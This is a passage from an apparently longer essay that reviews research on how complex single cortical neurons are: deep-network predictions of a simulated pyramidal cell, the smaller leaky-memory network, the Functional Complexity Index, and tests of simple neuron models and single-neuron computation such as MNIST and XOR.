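To test premise 1 on a neuron, researchers must first choose which output to predict, how accurately, from which inputs and with what kinds of model. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) made these choices for one cell in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*. They had first posted the study online in 2019, and the journal *Neuron* published an expanded version in 2021. Beniaguev (2023) reprints that version in his doctoral thesis, *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers*.

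### The simulated cell

The target system was a detailed model of a neuron, not a living cell. Etay Hay and colleagues had published the model in 2011 to simulate a layer 5 pyramidal cell from the part of a rat's cortex that handles touch. Pyramidal cells are the most common neurons in the cortex, and layer 5 is the fifth of its six layers, counting from the surface. Some of the cell's dendrites branch close to the cell body, while others form a tuft at the end of a long trunk.

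The simulation divides the dendrites into 639 compartments with 12 kinds of ion channel. Beniaguev and his colleagues gave each compartment one excitatory synapse, which pushes the cell towards firing, and one inhibitory synapse, which holds it back, for a total of 1,278 inputs. A real cell of this type has many more synapses, so they sent more spikes to the longer compartments. The total input was comparable to 8,000 excitatory synapses receiving one spike per second each and 2,000 inhibitory synapses receiving four spikes per second each.

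The input spikes arrived at random, at average rates that changed over periods of ten milliseconds to a second. The cell fired about once a second. The researchers simulated more than 200 hours of its activity and set aside some of the data for testing.

### What counts as a good prediction

The researchers divided time into one-millisecond steps. For each step, the network received a record of which inputs had recently been active and predicted both the voltage at the cell body and the probability of a spike.

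They mostly used temporal convolutional networks. In the first layer, each unit takes a weighted sum of all the inputs over a short stretch of time. The network applies the same weights at every millisecond, so each unit produces a continuous signal, called a channel. Units in the next layer combine several milliseconds of these channels, so higher layers use a longer stretch of the past.

The cell is silent in 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds, so a network that never predicted a spike would be right 99.9% of the time. The researchers therefore scored the spike predictions by the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. With an AUC of 0.991, about nine of the 999 milliseconds without a spike in a typical second still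 rank above the one with a spike.

Some of those nine may be right next to the spike, since the AUC counts an error of one millisecond the same as a larger one. To get a definite list of predicted spikes, the researchers set the cut-off so that 0.2% of milliseconds without a spike were counted as spikes, or about two false alarms for every real spike. They therefore also compared the timing of the predicted and real spike trains, and found a close match.

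They first tried the method on an integrate-and-fire neuron, a kind of point neuron in which the effect of each input fades over time. A network with a single hidden unit predicted this neuron with an AUC of 0.9973. They could tell from its weights which synapses were excitatory and how quickly the voltage faded, although nobody had given the network this information.

### Five to eight layers

The detailed cell was much harder to predict. The first network to predict it well had seven layers of 128 channels and used the last 153 milliseconds of input. It reached an AUC of 0.9911 and accounted for 94.6% of the variation in voltage. Its seven layers contain 896 units in total, which is presumably where popular accounts got their figure of about 1,000 artificial neurons. The best network with one hidden layer had an AUC of 0.9769. On average, it ranked about 23 of every 1,000 milliseconds without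 a spike above a millisecond with one, compared with about nine for the seven-layer network.

For the 2021 version, the researchers trained 137 networks with different numbers of layers and channels and different lengths of input history. For the full cell, only networks with five to eight layers reached an AUC of 0.9910, which the researchers counted as good enough. Training all the networks in the study took the equivalent of one graphics processor running for 3.4 years.

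The threshold of 0.9910 is just below the score of the seven-layer network. Beniaguev and his co-authors acknowledge that a different threshold would change the exact numbers but not the general pattern. A single hidden layer is enough for an AUC of 0.97. The figure of five to eight layers therefore depends on the cell, the accuracy required and the kind of network used.

### What NMDA receptors add

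Most of the difficulty came from the NMDA receptors. The excitatory synapses in the simulation had both NMDA and AMPA receptors, which respond to the same chemical signal. AMPA receptors let current in at any voltage, and the current fades within a few milliseconds. NMDA receptors let in very little current at the cell's resting voltage, because magnesium ions block their channels. A higher voltage drives the magnesium out. With the simulation's settings, a rise of 10 millivolts near the resting voltage makes the NMDA channels about 2.2 times as conductive.

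The current that flows in raises the voltage further, which unblocks more channels. If several neighbouring synapses are active together, this feedback can produce a surge in the branch, called an NMDA spike, that none of them could cause alone. The effect of one input therefore depends on which of its neighbours are active, so the branch does not simply add up its inputs. NMDA currents fade slowly, over about 70 milliseconds, so inputs can interact even if they arrive at different times.

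Beniaguev and colleagues tested this by removing the NMDA currents from the simulation and increasing the input until the cell again fired about once a second. A network with one hidden layer of 128 units, using only the last 43 milliseconds of input, then reached an AUC of 0.9913. The simulated cell still had all its branches and its other ion channels. The single-unit network that had worked for the integrate-and-fire neuron still failed, so the cell was more complex than a point neuron.

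Further tests in the 2021 version show that the receptors and the branches both make the cell harder to predict. The cell became easier to predict when the researchers restricted its synapses to smaller parts of the dendritic tree. Even a weak NMDA current made it considerably harder to predict, and strengthening the current made it harder still, though by less and less.

The researchers also studied a single branch of a simulated mouse neuron with nine NMDA synapses. A network with four hidden units was enough to predict the branch's effect on the cell body. The branch responded differently when its synapses were activated from the tip inwards than in the reverse order. Although the network had trained only on random inputs, it predicted the peak voltage for different orders with a correlation of 0.99.

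These experiments identify the mechanism that makes the cell hard for such networks to predict. A branch that responds strongly only when neighbouring synapses are active together might well help a neuron recognise patterns. Removing the receptors made the cell easier to predict, but the researchers did not test whether it also made the cell worse at anything.

### What the network reproduces

The network was fitted to a simulated neuron, so it also reproduces any errors in the simulation. For example, if the simulated NMDA currents are too strong, the network may be deeper than it would need to be to predict a real cell.

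The seven-layer network also predicted the cell closely on some inputs unlike those used in training. Beniaguev and his co-authors activated only some clusters of synapses, made the inputs rise and fall in rhythm, or removed all inhibition. Deeper networks tended to generalize better to these changes, so some of the extra layers may be useful mainly for covering a wider range of inputs.

The synapses' strengths also stayed fixed, so the network learned only one of the input-output maps the cell might have. In 2020 the researchers wrote that learning in the cell would change only the first layer of the equivalent network, because the weights of its hidden layers represent the cell's fixed properties. In 2021 they allowed that other changes in a neuron, such as changes to a whole branch, might alter the deeper layers too.

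This matters for premise 3. When engineers train a seven-layer network to classify handwritten digits, they adjust every layer. If a neuron can adjust mainly the first layer, it can reach only a small part of the model class, so what the network can do under other settings is weak evidence of what the neuron can do.

### Is the upper bound tight?

The researchers acknowledged from the start that their network gave only an upper bound on the size needed, and that their training might have missed a much smaller one. They had tried only two designs, fully connected and temporal convolutional networks, and expected that a wider search would find smaller ones.

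They kept this caveat in 2021 but added that their result "might be a relatively tight upper bound", meaning that the smallest sufficient network might not be much smaller than theirs. They argued that, because their method had found a tiny network for a simple integrate-and-fire neuron, it would also have found a small one for the cortical cell if the cell's input-output map were simple.

The argument has some force, because it shows that the researchers' training method does not make every neuron look complicated. But an integrate-and-fire neuron does little more than take a weighted sum of recent inputs, which is what one unit of a convolutional network does. Another cell could have a short description that this kind of network cannot express compactly, just as the lamp with a push-button can be described compactly only by a network with memory. The researchers released their data so that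 others could look for smaller models, and in 2023 another group found one.

### A network with memory that fades

In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023), Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues suspected that the convolutional network was large because its design did not suit the task. They built a network whose parts correspond loosely to those of a neuron and trained it on the same simulated cell with the same 1,278 inputs.

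At every millisecond the network goes through four steps. It first updates a trace for each synapse, which jumps when a spike arrives and then fades. A small network with one hidden layer next combines these traces with the contents of a set of memory units, and proposes a new value for each unit. Each unit then moves part of the way from its old value to the proposed one. Finally, a weighted sum of the memory units gives the probability of a spike and the voltage. Leaving out a factor that scales the updates, the rule for a memory unit is

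mₜ = κmₜ₋₁ + (1 − κ)uₜ, with κ = e^(−1/τ),

where mₜ is its value at millisecond t, uₜ is the proposed value, and τ is the unit's time constant in milliseconds. If τ is 25, κ is about 0.96, so the unit keeps 96% of its old value at each step. Training sets the time constants along with the weights.

The table lists how many adjustable parameters each network needed to reach the 2021 study's threshold. Spieler and colleagues used the long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older design with memory, for comparison.

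| Network | Adjustable parameters | How it handles the past |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal convolutional network | about 10 million | separate weights for each millisecond |
| LSTM | 266,000 | memory controlled by learned gates |
| Expressive Leaky Memory neuron | 53,000 | memory that fades at learned rates |
| The same, with inputs grouped by branch | 8,104 | memory that fades at learned rates |

In the smallest version, Spieler and colleagues summed the weighted inputs from neighbouring synapses, as if they were on one branch, and passed only these sums to the small network. A version with 45 groups of synapses and 15 memory units had 5,329 parameters and an AUC of over 0.9915. It scored higher than the original seven-layer network, which had nearly 2,000 times as many parameters.

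Part of the reduction in size comes from how the networks represent time. A convolutional network needs a separate weight for every millisecond of a fading effect, while a memory unit represents the fading with one time constant. If a convolutional network's first layer has 128 channels and covers 50 milliseconds of 1,278 inputs, that layer alone needs 128 × 50 × 1,278, or about 8.2 million weights. The larger number of weights is therefore due more to the convolutional design than to anything the cell does.

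### What the smaller network changes

If size means the number of parameters, the bound from 2021 was not tight. The researchers could reply that they were estimating the number of layers and never offered ten million as a measure of the cell's complexity. But the number of layers also depends on the design. The network with fading memory passes its inputs through only one hidden layer each millisecond and feeds the result back in at the next, so a signal can go through the same layer 150 times in 150 milliseconds. Counted this way, the small network is far deeper than the large one, although it has far fewer parts.

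The smaller network does not show that the cell is simple. When Spieler and colleagues removed its hidden layer, so that the inputs combined only by addition, its predictions became much worse. The network also needed between 10 and 20 memory units, many more than most simplified neuron models have. Their results therefore support the earlier study's conclusion that the cell combines its inputs non-linearly, but show that a smaller model can capture this.

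The smallest version also depends on information that the convolutional network did not have. Inputs next to each other in the dataset's list usually belong to the same branch, and the smallest version uses this order to group its inputs. Its predictions got worse when the grouping ignored the order. However, the version with 53,000 parameters did not use the order, and it is still about 200 times smaller than the convolutional network. The figure of 5,329 parameters is also not a lower bound on the size needed.

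Spieler and colleagues also trained larger versions on tasks unrelated to neurons. In one, the network received a picture of 128 × 128 pixels, one pixel at a time, and had to detect whether a path connected two dots. A version with 150 memory units and about 100,000 parameters was right 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

This does not show that the neuron could solve the task too. The network that solved it has different weights from the one that matches the neuron, and about twelve times as many parameters as the smallest network in the table. Spieler and colleagues warn against drawing direct conclusions about what biological neurons can learn, noting that their training method was not biologically plausible and that they used larger networks than they had needed to match the cell.

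### Scoring neurons by how badly a network predicts them

In the 2021 experiment, the researchers fixed the accuracy and looked for the smallest network that reached it. In the study that the Hebrew University publicised in July 2026, Ido Aizenbud and colleagues instead fixed the network and measured how accurately it could predict different neurons. This gives each neuron a score, the Functional Complexity Index, without a long search for the smallest network that can predict it.

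The study appeared in the journal PNAS, and the group released the trained networks as *FCI neuron TCNs* (Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, 2026). Each is a temporal convolutional network with three layers of 128 channels. The index is

FCI = log₁₀(1000(1 − AUC)) / log₁₀(1000(1 − 0.9)).

The denominator is log₁₀ 100 = 2, so the index is 0 when the AUC is 0.999 and 1 when it is 0.9. The test data for every neuron average exactly one spike per second, so 1000(1 − AUC) is roughly the number of empty milliseconds in each second that rank above the one with the spike.

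For one human neuron from layers 2 and 3, the AUC was 0.99319, which is 0.00681 short of 1. Multiplying that shortfall by 1,000 gives 6.81, and the index is half the base-10 logarithm of 6.81, or about 0.417. For a rat neuron from the same layers, the AUC was 0.99717, so the same calculation gives 2.83 and an index of 0.226.

The group scored 24 detailed neuron models, three from each cortical layer in each species. For each model, they trained three networks from different random starting points and used the network that predicted best.

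| Level of the cortex | Index for three rat neurons | Index for three human neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Layers 2 and 3 | 0.188–0.226 | 0.417–0.429 |
| Layer 4 | 0.203–0.245 | 0.363–0.396 |
| Layer 5 | 0.234–0.251 | 0.362–0.393 |
| Layer 6 | 0.197–0.240 | 0.315–0.400 |

Every human neuron scored higher than every rat neuron. The averages are 0.38 and 0.22, so about twice as many empty milliseconds rank above the spike for a typical human neuron as for a typical rat neuron. The ratio of the averages, 1.7, has no such meaning because it depends on the 1,000 in the formula. Replacing 1,000 with 10,000 would lower the ratio to 1.2 without changing the networks or their predictions.

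According to the abstract of this study's preprint, *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*, the difference comes mainly from the dendrites and the NMDA receptors. Human neurons have more dendritic membrane and a different branching pattern, and their NMDA receptors are denser and respond more steeply to voltage. This fits the 2021 result that NMDA currents and branching together make a neuron hard to predict. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, a review, compares one human and one rat neuron from cortical layers 2 and 3. It reports that the human neuron was harder to predict at every network depth tested, so the difference between those two neurons does not depend on using a three-layer network.

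The scores depend somewhat on luck in training. For one rat neuron from layer 5, the three networks gave 0.251, 0.270 and 0.315, the last of which equals the lowest human score. Taking the best of three reduces this problem, and the gap between the species is too large for luck to explain, but small differences between two neurons of the same species may be due to luck.

The earlier finding was that five to eight layers were needed, but for all 24 neurons, the best of the released three-layer networks had an AUC above 0.9910, the threshold from 2021. One of the rat models appears to be a version of the same Hay cell, and a three-layer network predicted it with an AUC of 0.997. The two versions differ, since the file names describe the newer models as having a simplified cell body and passive dendrites, whose membrane has no voltage-dependent channels except at the synapses. The training may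 also have improved. A few changes in the simulation or the training were apparently enough to reduce the number of layers needed to three.

### A simple relay with a human score

The index measures how well one kind of network, trained in one way, can predict when a neuron fires. A system can get a high score without doing anything sophisticated. For example, a relay might receive one spike per second and pass it on after a random delay of 10 to 20 milliseconds, with each whole number equally likely. Even the best possible predictor could only give these 11 milliseconds the same probability, so the ten empty ones tie with the one that contains the spike. The AUC counts each tie as half an error, so 1000(1 − AUC) is about 5 and the index is log₁₀(5)/2, or 0.35. The relay therefore scores higher than all 12 rat neurons and two of the human ones.

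Restricting the index to systems that don't behave randomly would not rule out the relay if it set its delays with a pseudorandom generator, which is deterministic. The network would almost certainly predict this relay no better than the random one, and the relay would still only pass on spikes.

Human neurons may still score highly for more interesting reasons. Aizenbud and colleagues traced the difference to the dendrites and receptors, which real neurons use to combine signals. Knowing about these mechanisms makes it plausible that human neurons combine signals in more elaborate ways, which the score alone would not show.

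### From complexity to computing power

Unlike the press text, the preprint's abstract makes no claim about computing power based on the index. It opens with the question of whether the distinctive properties of human neurons could help explain human cognition, and it ends by describing the neurons' functional properties as "enhanced", but it mentions no task that a human neuron can do and a rat neuron cannot. The published paper's title also refers only to functional complexity.

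Three members of the group had taken the further step several years earlier. In the 2020 and 2021 versions of their study, Beniaguev and colleagues proposed using the size of the matching network as an index of a neuron's computational power, writing that "the larger it is the more sophisticated computations this neuron could perform". That sentence combines premises 2 and 3.

They added that the proposal holds only under certain assumptions, and in discussing these they considered whether their search might have missed a smaller network. They did not discuss whether the size of the smallest network would measure how much the neuron computes, or whether a neuron that computes more can do more. Their reservation concerned premise 1, and Spieler and colleagues have since shown that it was justified.

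## Where simple neuron models predict well enough

The seven-layer network and its smaller successor both had to predict one cell's spikes to the millisecond under random input. Many people who model neurons have other goals, such as predicting how active the cells of a circuit will be, or only what the animal will do. A much simpler model of each neuron may be enough for those goals.

A model can succeed at one of these aims and fail at another. It could be right almost all the time and still miss the few spikes that matter, just as someone who always predicts that a smoke alarm will stay silent is usually right but misses the fires. Conversely, a circuit might work just as well if its spikes came at slightly different times. The best test would be whether a model neuron can take over the real neuron's role in a task, but often nobody knows what that role is.

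### Predicting one cell's spikes

Simple models have long predicted spikes well under favourable conditions. In 2005 Brette and Gerstner tested an integrate-and-fire model with an added term that makes it harder to excite after it fires. It predicted 96% of the spikes in a detailed simulation of a neuron to within 2 milliseconds. Living cells are harder to predict, partly because they don't always respond the same way to the same current. In a 2012 review, Naud and Gerstner reported that simple models predicted between 60% and 82% of the predictable spikes of pyramidal cells in a dish.

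In those experiments on living cells, researchers injected current straight into the cell body, which bypasses whatever the dendrites do. In Open Philanthropy's 2019 notes, *A conversation with Professor Shaul Druckmann*, the Stanford neurobiologist described a modelling contest with the same weakness. Its organisers worked out what current to inject by assuming that inputs arrive at random places on the dendrites and that the dendrites simply add them up. If dendrites do work that way, a fairly simple model is enough, but the contest could not test whether they do.

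In a 2003 study that included the dendrites, Poirazi and colleagues activated the synapses of a simulated pyramidal cell in widely varied patterns and fitted small networks to its responses. A one-layer network explained 82% of the variance. A two-layer network, in which each branch applies its own non-linear function before the cell body combines the results, explained 94%. The second layer thus explained two-thirds of the variance that the one-layer network had missed. This supports the later finding that dendrites do more than add their inputs, although two layers were enough to reach this accuracy, rather than seven.

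### A touch on one whisker

In *Network-neuron interactions underlying sensory responses of layer 5 pyramidal tract neurons*, Bast, Fruengel and colleagues (2024) show how much the range of inputs matters. They simulated layer 5 cells in the part of a rat's cortex that receives signals from the whiskers. They used the spikes that such a cell would receive when someone moves one whisker of an anaesthetised rat, rather than random input. A model of the surrounding brain tissue, based on recordings and anatomy, supplied these spikes.

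They then looked for the simplest rule that would predict the simulated cell's spikes, and arrived at

P(spike) = f(E − I − r).

E is a weighted count of the excitatory synapses that were recently active, and I is the same for inhibitory ones. A synapse's weight depends on how many milliseconds ago it was active and on its distance from the cell body. Closer synapses count for more, and those beyond half a millimetre count for almost nothing. The penalty r is large just after the cell has fired and then fades, and f turns the total into a probability. For one simulated cell, including the penalty raised the rule's AUC from 0.949 to 0.990. Across seven simulated cells of different shapes and properties, the rule correctly predicted whether the cell would fire in the 25 milliseconds after the touch in 91% of cases on average.

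The cells' non-linear mechanisms were active. In one of the cells, a large calcium spike occurred at the main branch point of the dendrites in 18% of trials, but the rule predicted those trials about as well as the others. Removing the NMDA currents made the cell respond less often. The rule captured most of these currents' effect by giving distant synapses more weight and counting inputs over a longer time, but not all of it, since the AUC rose to 0.99999 without the currents.

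An AUC of 0.990 is close to the seven-layer network's 0.991, but the network was predicting responses to a far wider range of inputs. Bast and colleagues stress that their rule holds for one experimental condition and that such simplicity is probably not typical. In awake rats these cells more often fire in rapid bursts, which the rule cannot account for. The rule's success therefore puts a limit on what such a cell can be doing when someone moves a whisker of an anaesthetised rat, but not on what the cell could do with other input.

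### How much work the branches can add

Carlsmith reports a more general argument that dendrites add little computation, made by Dario Amodei, who was one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors. Amodei argues that many kinds of dendritic processing amount to adding up some of the inputs and applying a non-linear function to the sum. Dendrites form a tree, so signals can combine only where branches meet on the way to the cell body. If 1,000 inputs have to merge into one output, each junction that combines signals reduces their number by at least one, so there can be at most 999 such junctions. The number of non-linear functions therefore cannot exceed the number of inputs.

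Carlsmith illustrates this with the point neuron to which he allowed 1,010 operations, one for each of its 1,000 inputs and ten for its threshold. Suppose instead that the inputs arrive on ten branches, 100 on each, and that each branch's non-linear function also costs ten. Every branch takes 100 + 10 operations, and the cell body needs another 10 to add up the branches and 10 for its own function:

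10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120.

The branches let the neuron respond in more interesting ways but add only 11% to the computation. Even with as many non-linear functions as inputs, the total would be only about eleven times that of the point neuron. These low totals depend on the tree shape. If each of the ten branches received all 1,000 inputs, as units in a fully connected network do, the total would be 10,120.

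The network of Spieler and colleagues needed far fewer parameters once it grouped its inputs by branch, which is consistent with this argument. But the argument assumes that each non-linear function takes little computation and does not have to be repeated many times. Spikes can also travel back up the dendrites, which lets branches affect one another, although the dendritic tree still limits how much.

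The calculation also depends on how often a model has to update. If each of 1,000 synapses receives one spike per second, only about one spike arrives per millisecond, and a model can add it with one operation. But if the model has to apply a non-linear function to each of 100 dendritic branches every millisecond, that takes 1,000 operations per millisecond. Carlsmith allows that dendrites could increase the computation needed a hundredfold or more in this way.

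Druckmann was not persuaded that small networks are enough, and called them "really just a guess" about how neurons respond to realistic input. A detailed simulation solves very many equations, so he thought there must be some inputs for which only a giant network could match it. Nobody knows how often a neuron receives such inputs. He also suspected that random input makes neurons look simpler than they are, because dendrites respond most non-linearly when neighbouring synapses are active together, and there is evidence that this happens in living brains. The whisker simulations are a small piece of evidence against his view, since input modelled on a living brain produced responses that were easy to predict.

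Druckmann's doubts were about what it takes to match a neuron. But he told Open Philanthropy that he would be extremely surprised if working models of human intelligence contained much biophysical detail, because simple artificial units can produce the same non-linearities more efficiently.

### Predicting neurons from other neurons

In living animals, researchers can rarely record the input to each synapse, but they can record many neurons at once. Lynn (2025) used such recordings in *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity* to ask how well a model can predict one neuron's activity from that of other neurons if each contributes separately and their combinations have no effect.

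He divided time into short windows and counted each neuron as active (1) or silent (0) in each. For every target neuron, he measured how often it was active together with each of the others. Many models can reproduce these pairwise figures. Lynn used the one that is as random as possible in every other respect, so that it assumes nothing about combinations. If x₁ to xₙ are the states of the other neurons, it is

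P(active) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ)),

where the weights w and the constant b come from the data. This is the formula for a logistic artificial neuron, which is a point neuron with a gradual threshold.

The recordings do not show which neurons have synapses on which, so an algorithm chose the inputs. It repeatedly added the neuron that most improved the prediction, and stopped when the model also gave the right pairwise figures for all the neurons the algorithm had left out. Lynn then calculated how much of the uncertainty about the target, in bits, the model removed. The table gives the results for the median neuron.

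| Recording | Neurons recorded | Length of window | Inputs chosen | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse hippocampus, running on a virtual track | 1,485 | 33 ms | 214 | over 90% |
| Mouse visual cortex, viewing natural images | 11,445 | 667 ms | 108 | 91% |
| Brain of the roundworm *C. elegans* | 128 | 588 ms | 5 | 62% |
| Salamander retina | 160 | 20 ms | 100 | about 30% |

Results for the visual cortex were nearly the same when the mouse saw only a grey screen. In the hippocampus, 15 inputs were enough to remove half the uncertainty. Lynn had fitted the models only to pairs of neurons, but they also predicted how often three hippocampal neurons were active together. For 99.85% of these rates, the prediction was correct to within the measurement error. Models with randomly chosen inputs did much worse at this. Lynn concluded that "most neurons are described by simple artificial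 models", despite their intricate biology.

The method could have shown that simple models predict poorly. If a neuron computed XOR of two independent inputs, neither input alone would help predict its output, and a model based on those two would remove no uncertainty. But the high figures do not show that neurons simply add up what arrives at their synapses, because the neurons chosen as inputs need not send signals to the neuron being predicted. Suppose neuron Y fires when exactly one of A and B does, and Y in turn makes neuron Z fire. The algorithm would choose Z as an input to Y and predict Y perfectly with a single weight. Lynn acknowledges that his weights can reflect shared influences as well as real connections. He also found that a neuron could lose nearly 90% of its chosen inputs without any loss of information, which means that many different sets of neurons predict the same neuron.

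Most of the recordings are also slow, because researchers made them by calcium imaging, which detects a glow that follows a cell's electrical activity. In the visual cortex, the model only has to predict whether a neuron was active at some point in a 667-millisecond window, whereas the seven-layer network had to predict the millisecond of each spike. The figures are also averages over whatever the animal was doing. If a neuron responded in a special way to a combination of inputs that arrived once an hour, that response would hardly change the average, even if it mattered to the animal.

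Lynn used only one electrical recording, from the retina, and his models did worst there. He attributes this to missing inputs, because the retinal cells he modeled get most of their information from light-sensitive cells that were not recorded. That is a good explanation, but the main result still has no support from electrical recordings. The mouse hippocampus recording probably also missed many inputs, since a mouse neuron has thousands or tens of thousands.

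Lynn's result is therefore compatible with the deep-network experiments, because a neuron could be hard to predict from its synapses under random input but easy to predict from other neurons in a running mouse. The simple model may be enough for someone who wants to know roughly how active each cell will be.

### A fly brain made of simple neurons

Researchers have mapped the neurons and synapses of a fly's brain, and they can use this map, called a connectome, to test simple neuron models in a whole circuit. In 2024 Shiu and colleagues used the map's connections to simulate the fly brain with integrate-and-fire neurons. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), they had to fit only one number, an overall scale for synapse strength, and 91% of 164 predictions agreed with experiments. Also in 2024, Lappalainen and colleagues built a network from the map of the fly's visual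 system and trained its remaining settings on a task. The network predicted how particular visual neurons respond.

In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) ran a larger simulation, of 172,433 neurons, with the same settings as Shiu and colleagues. They tested 15 pathways whose function biologists already knew. For each pathway, they also ran a control that shuffled which neurons were connected but kept each neuron's number of connections the same. Seven of the 15 pathways met all the criteria. For example, sugar receptors activated the neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts, and neurons that detect approaching objects activated the neuron that triggers escape.

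Some other pathways worked only after Minnick and colleagues added something to the model. The escape neuron failed to activate the jump muscle's motor neuron until they added an electrical connection that the map does not show. Other pathways needed background activity. These failures seem to have come more from missing information about the brain than from the simplicity of the model's neurons, although Minnick and colleagues did not check this by rerunning the simulation with detailed neurons.

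Simple neuron models could also produce the wrong activity in a correctly wired circuit. With every synapse at its predicted strength, an odour activated 68% of the Kenyon cells, which represent smells, compared with 5% to 10% in a real fly. Minnick and colleagues corrected this by reducing the output of one class of neurons to 15% of its original strength. *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* (2026) describes another whole-brain simulation that used Shiu and colleagues' settings but treated weak connections differently. It reproduced 8 of 13 benchmark results from Shiu and colleagues.

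When Minnick and colleagues connected their network to a simulated body, the fly reached 95% of the odour sources in a set of obstacle courses. It reached 18% with shuffled wiring, and 2% when they replayed its leg movements with its senses switched off. These results show that the wiring and the senses matter, but they are weaker evidence of how detailed the model neurons must be, because a program that turns towards the stronger smell might also do well. Druckmann made a similar point about the tasks neuroscientists usually give animals, such as choosing between two responses. A few very simple neurons can do these tasks, and so can models that do not resemble neurons.

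A network with the fly's wiring can also learn tasks that no fly performs. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026) made the strength of every connection adjustable and trained the network on additions such as 38 + 45. The result shows that a network with this wiring can add for some choice of connection strengths, but it doesn't show that a fly could learn to add.

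### The crab's stomach and the locust's escape

In crabs and related animals, a circuit of about 30 neurons produces the rhythms that move the stomach. Models that ignore the shape of each neuron but include its ion channels reproduce these rhythms well. In 2004 Prinz and colleagues simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of part of this circuit and found that very different synapse strengths and cell properties gave very similar rhythms. A model that reproduces the rhythm well may therefore still have the wrong synapse strengths and cell properties.

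Carlsmith thought one could probably produce the rhythms without modelling neurons at all. But Eve Marder, an expert on the circuit, told him that its biological mechanisms also help it switch smoothly between modes of operation, which most models cannot reproduce. Whether a simple model is good enough depends on whether the task is only to keep a rhythm or also to change it.

One neuron in the locust helps it jump away from approaching objects. Researchers think that electrical processes in the neuron's dendrites and cell body calculate logarithms, a multiplication and an addition. A computer can do this arithmetic directly, with far less computing than a detailed model of those processes would take.

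### Simple models are reported where they work

Carlsmith warns that successes like these may be a biased sample. The circuits that researchers have not yet described with simple models may be the ones where such models fail. Researchers also have an incentive to present their results favourably. But there is a less worrying explanation for part of the pattern, which is that many of the successes concern the senses or the control of muscles, where it is easier to measure a circuit's inputs and outputs.

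Druckmann thought that neuroscientists tend to move away from details that are hard to study, whether or not they matter. Detailed models of single neurons appeared often in leading journals in the 1990s but had almost disappeared from them by 2019. He attributed this to a lack of data to build them, and did not think anyone had shown that the details average out across many neurons. Researchers are unlikely to discover where simple models fall short if few of them build detailed ones.

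How well a model of the roundworm's nervous system seems to do depends on the standard. Lynn's models removed 62% of the uncertainty about the worm's neurons. Yet Stephen Larson, who works on a project to simulate the whole worm, had told Carlsmith by 2020 that no model captured even half of what its nervous system does. Lynn's models could use the activity of the worm's other neurons at the same moment, whereas a simulation has to generate all of that activity itself.

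One remedy is to set the tests in advance and report the failures. Minnick and colleagues wrote down the success criteria before running each of their 15 pathways, so readers can see that seven passed and what the others lacked.

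## Tests of what a single neuron can compute

The most direct test of whether a neuron can do what a deep network does is to give the neuron one of the network's tasks. Beniaguev, Segev and London proposed testing a neuron on handwritten digits in 2020, and Paul Christiano doubted that one cortical neuron could do it. Several groups have since given tasks to single neurons, most of them simulated.

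### How hard is it to recognise a digit?

A neuron that recognised digits would be impressive only if it did better than a point neuron, which can do quite well. In *Can Single Neurons Solve MNIST?*, Jones and Kording (2020) chose the digits 3 and 5 from the standard MNIST collection, the pair that a linear classifier separated least accurately. The linear classifier, which takes one weighted sum of the pixels as a point neuron would, still got 88% right.

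They compared it with a network shaped like a dendritic tree. Each unit takes two inputs, applies a non-linear function and passes on one output, so 1,024 pixels merge into a single output over ten layers. The tree got 92% right. When they joined 32 copies, each receiving the whole image, accuracy rose to 96%. An ordinary two-layer network with about as many adjustable weights got 97%.

Training could change the weights at every junction of this tree, but Beniaguev and his colleagues expected learning in a real neuron to change mainly the synapses. The result therefore shows what a tree-shaped network can do, but a neuron may be less flexible.

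Non-linear dendrites don't guarantee an advantage either. *The gradient clusteron* describes a simplified neuron with non-linear dendrites that classified all ten digits with 85% to 89% accuracy, while logistic regression, which uses weighted sums, got about 93%. Sorting images into ten classes also requires comparing ten scores, and a neuron has only one output. Whether Christiano was right depends on which digits the neuron has to tell apart and how much better than a weighted sum it has to do.

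### A complicated cell trained as a perceptron

In *Perceptron Learning and Classification in a Modeled Cortical Pyramidal Cell* (2020), Moldwin and Segev used the perceptron learning rule to train a detailed model of a layer 5 cell from Hay and colleagues, who also built the model cell that Beniaguev's network had to predict. The rule strengthens the active synapses when the cell fails to fire for a pattern it should respond to, and weakens them when the cell fires for a pattern it shouldn't.

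The cell had to learn which patterns in a fixed set to fire for, and to tell two patterns apart after noise had switched some of their inputs on or off. It did about as well as an artificial perceptron. Predicting this kind of cell had taken a seven-layer network, but with this training the cell performed much like a single unit of such a network. However, the tasks were ones a perceptron can do, and the learning rule did not account for how the cell's branches combine their inputs, so the cell might do more with a different rule and a harder task.

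### Exclusive-or in a human dendrite

A clearer test is a problem that a point neuron cannot solve with any choice of weights, such as XOR, the task from the bucket experiment. In XOR, the neuron should respond to either of two inputs alone but not to both together. *Contribution of sublinear and supralinear dendritic integration to neuronal computations* explains that a neuron with only excitatory synapses cannot compute XOR unless some part of the neuron responds less when more input arrives.

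In 2020 Gidon and colleagues reported such a response in human neurons from layers 2 and 3, whose upper dendrites can produce calcium spikes. According to *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, the spikes occur when either of two input pathways is active but not when both are. *Glutamate spillover drives robust all-or-none dendritic plateau potentials* specifies that the dendrite solved the XOR problem in simulations.

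Unlike the dendrite, the cell body fires when one or both pathways are active. Other neurons receive only the spikes that leave along the axon, so in this arrangement they do not receive the dendrite's XOR result. The finding shows that part of a neuron can compute XOR, which a point neuron cannot, but it does not yet show that a neuron can output the result.

### Binding colours to shapes

Another such problem is feature binding. Suppose a neuron should fire for a green triangle or an orange square, but not for a green square or an orange triangle. Let g, o, t and s be the amounts that green, orange, triangle and square add to a point neuron's total, and θ its threshold. To fire for the right pairs, it needs

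g + t > θ and o + s > θ,

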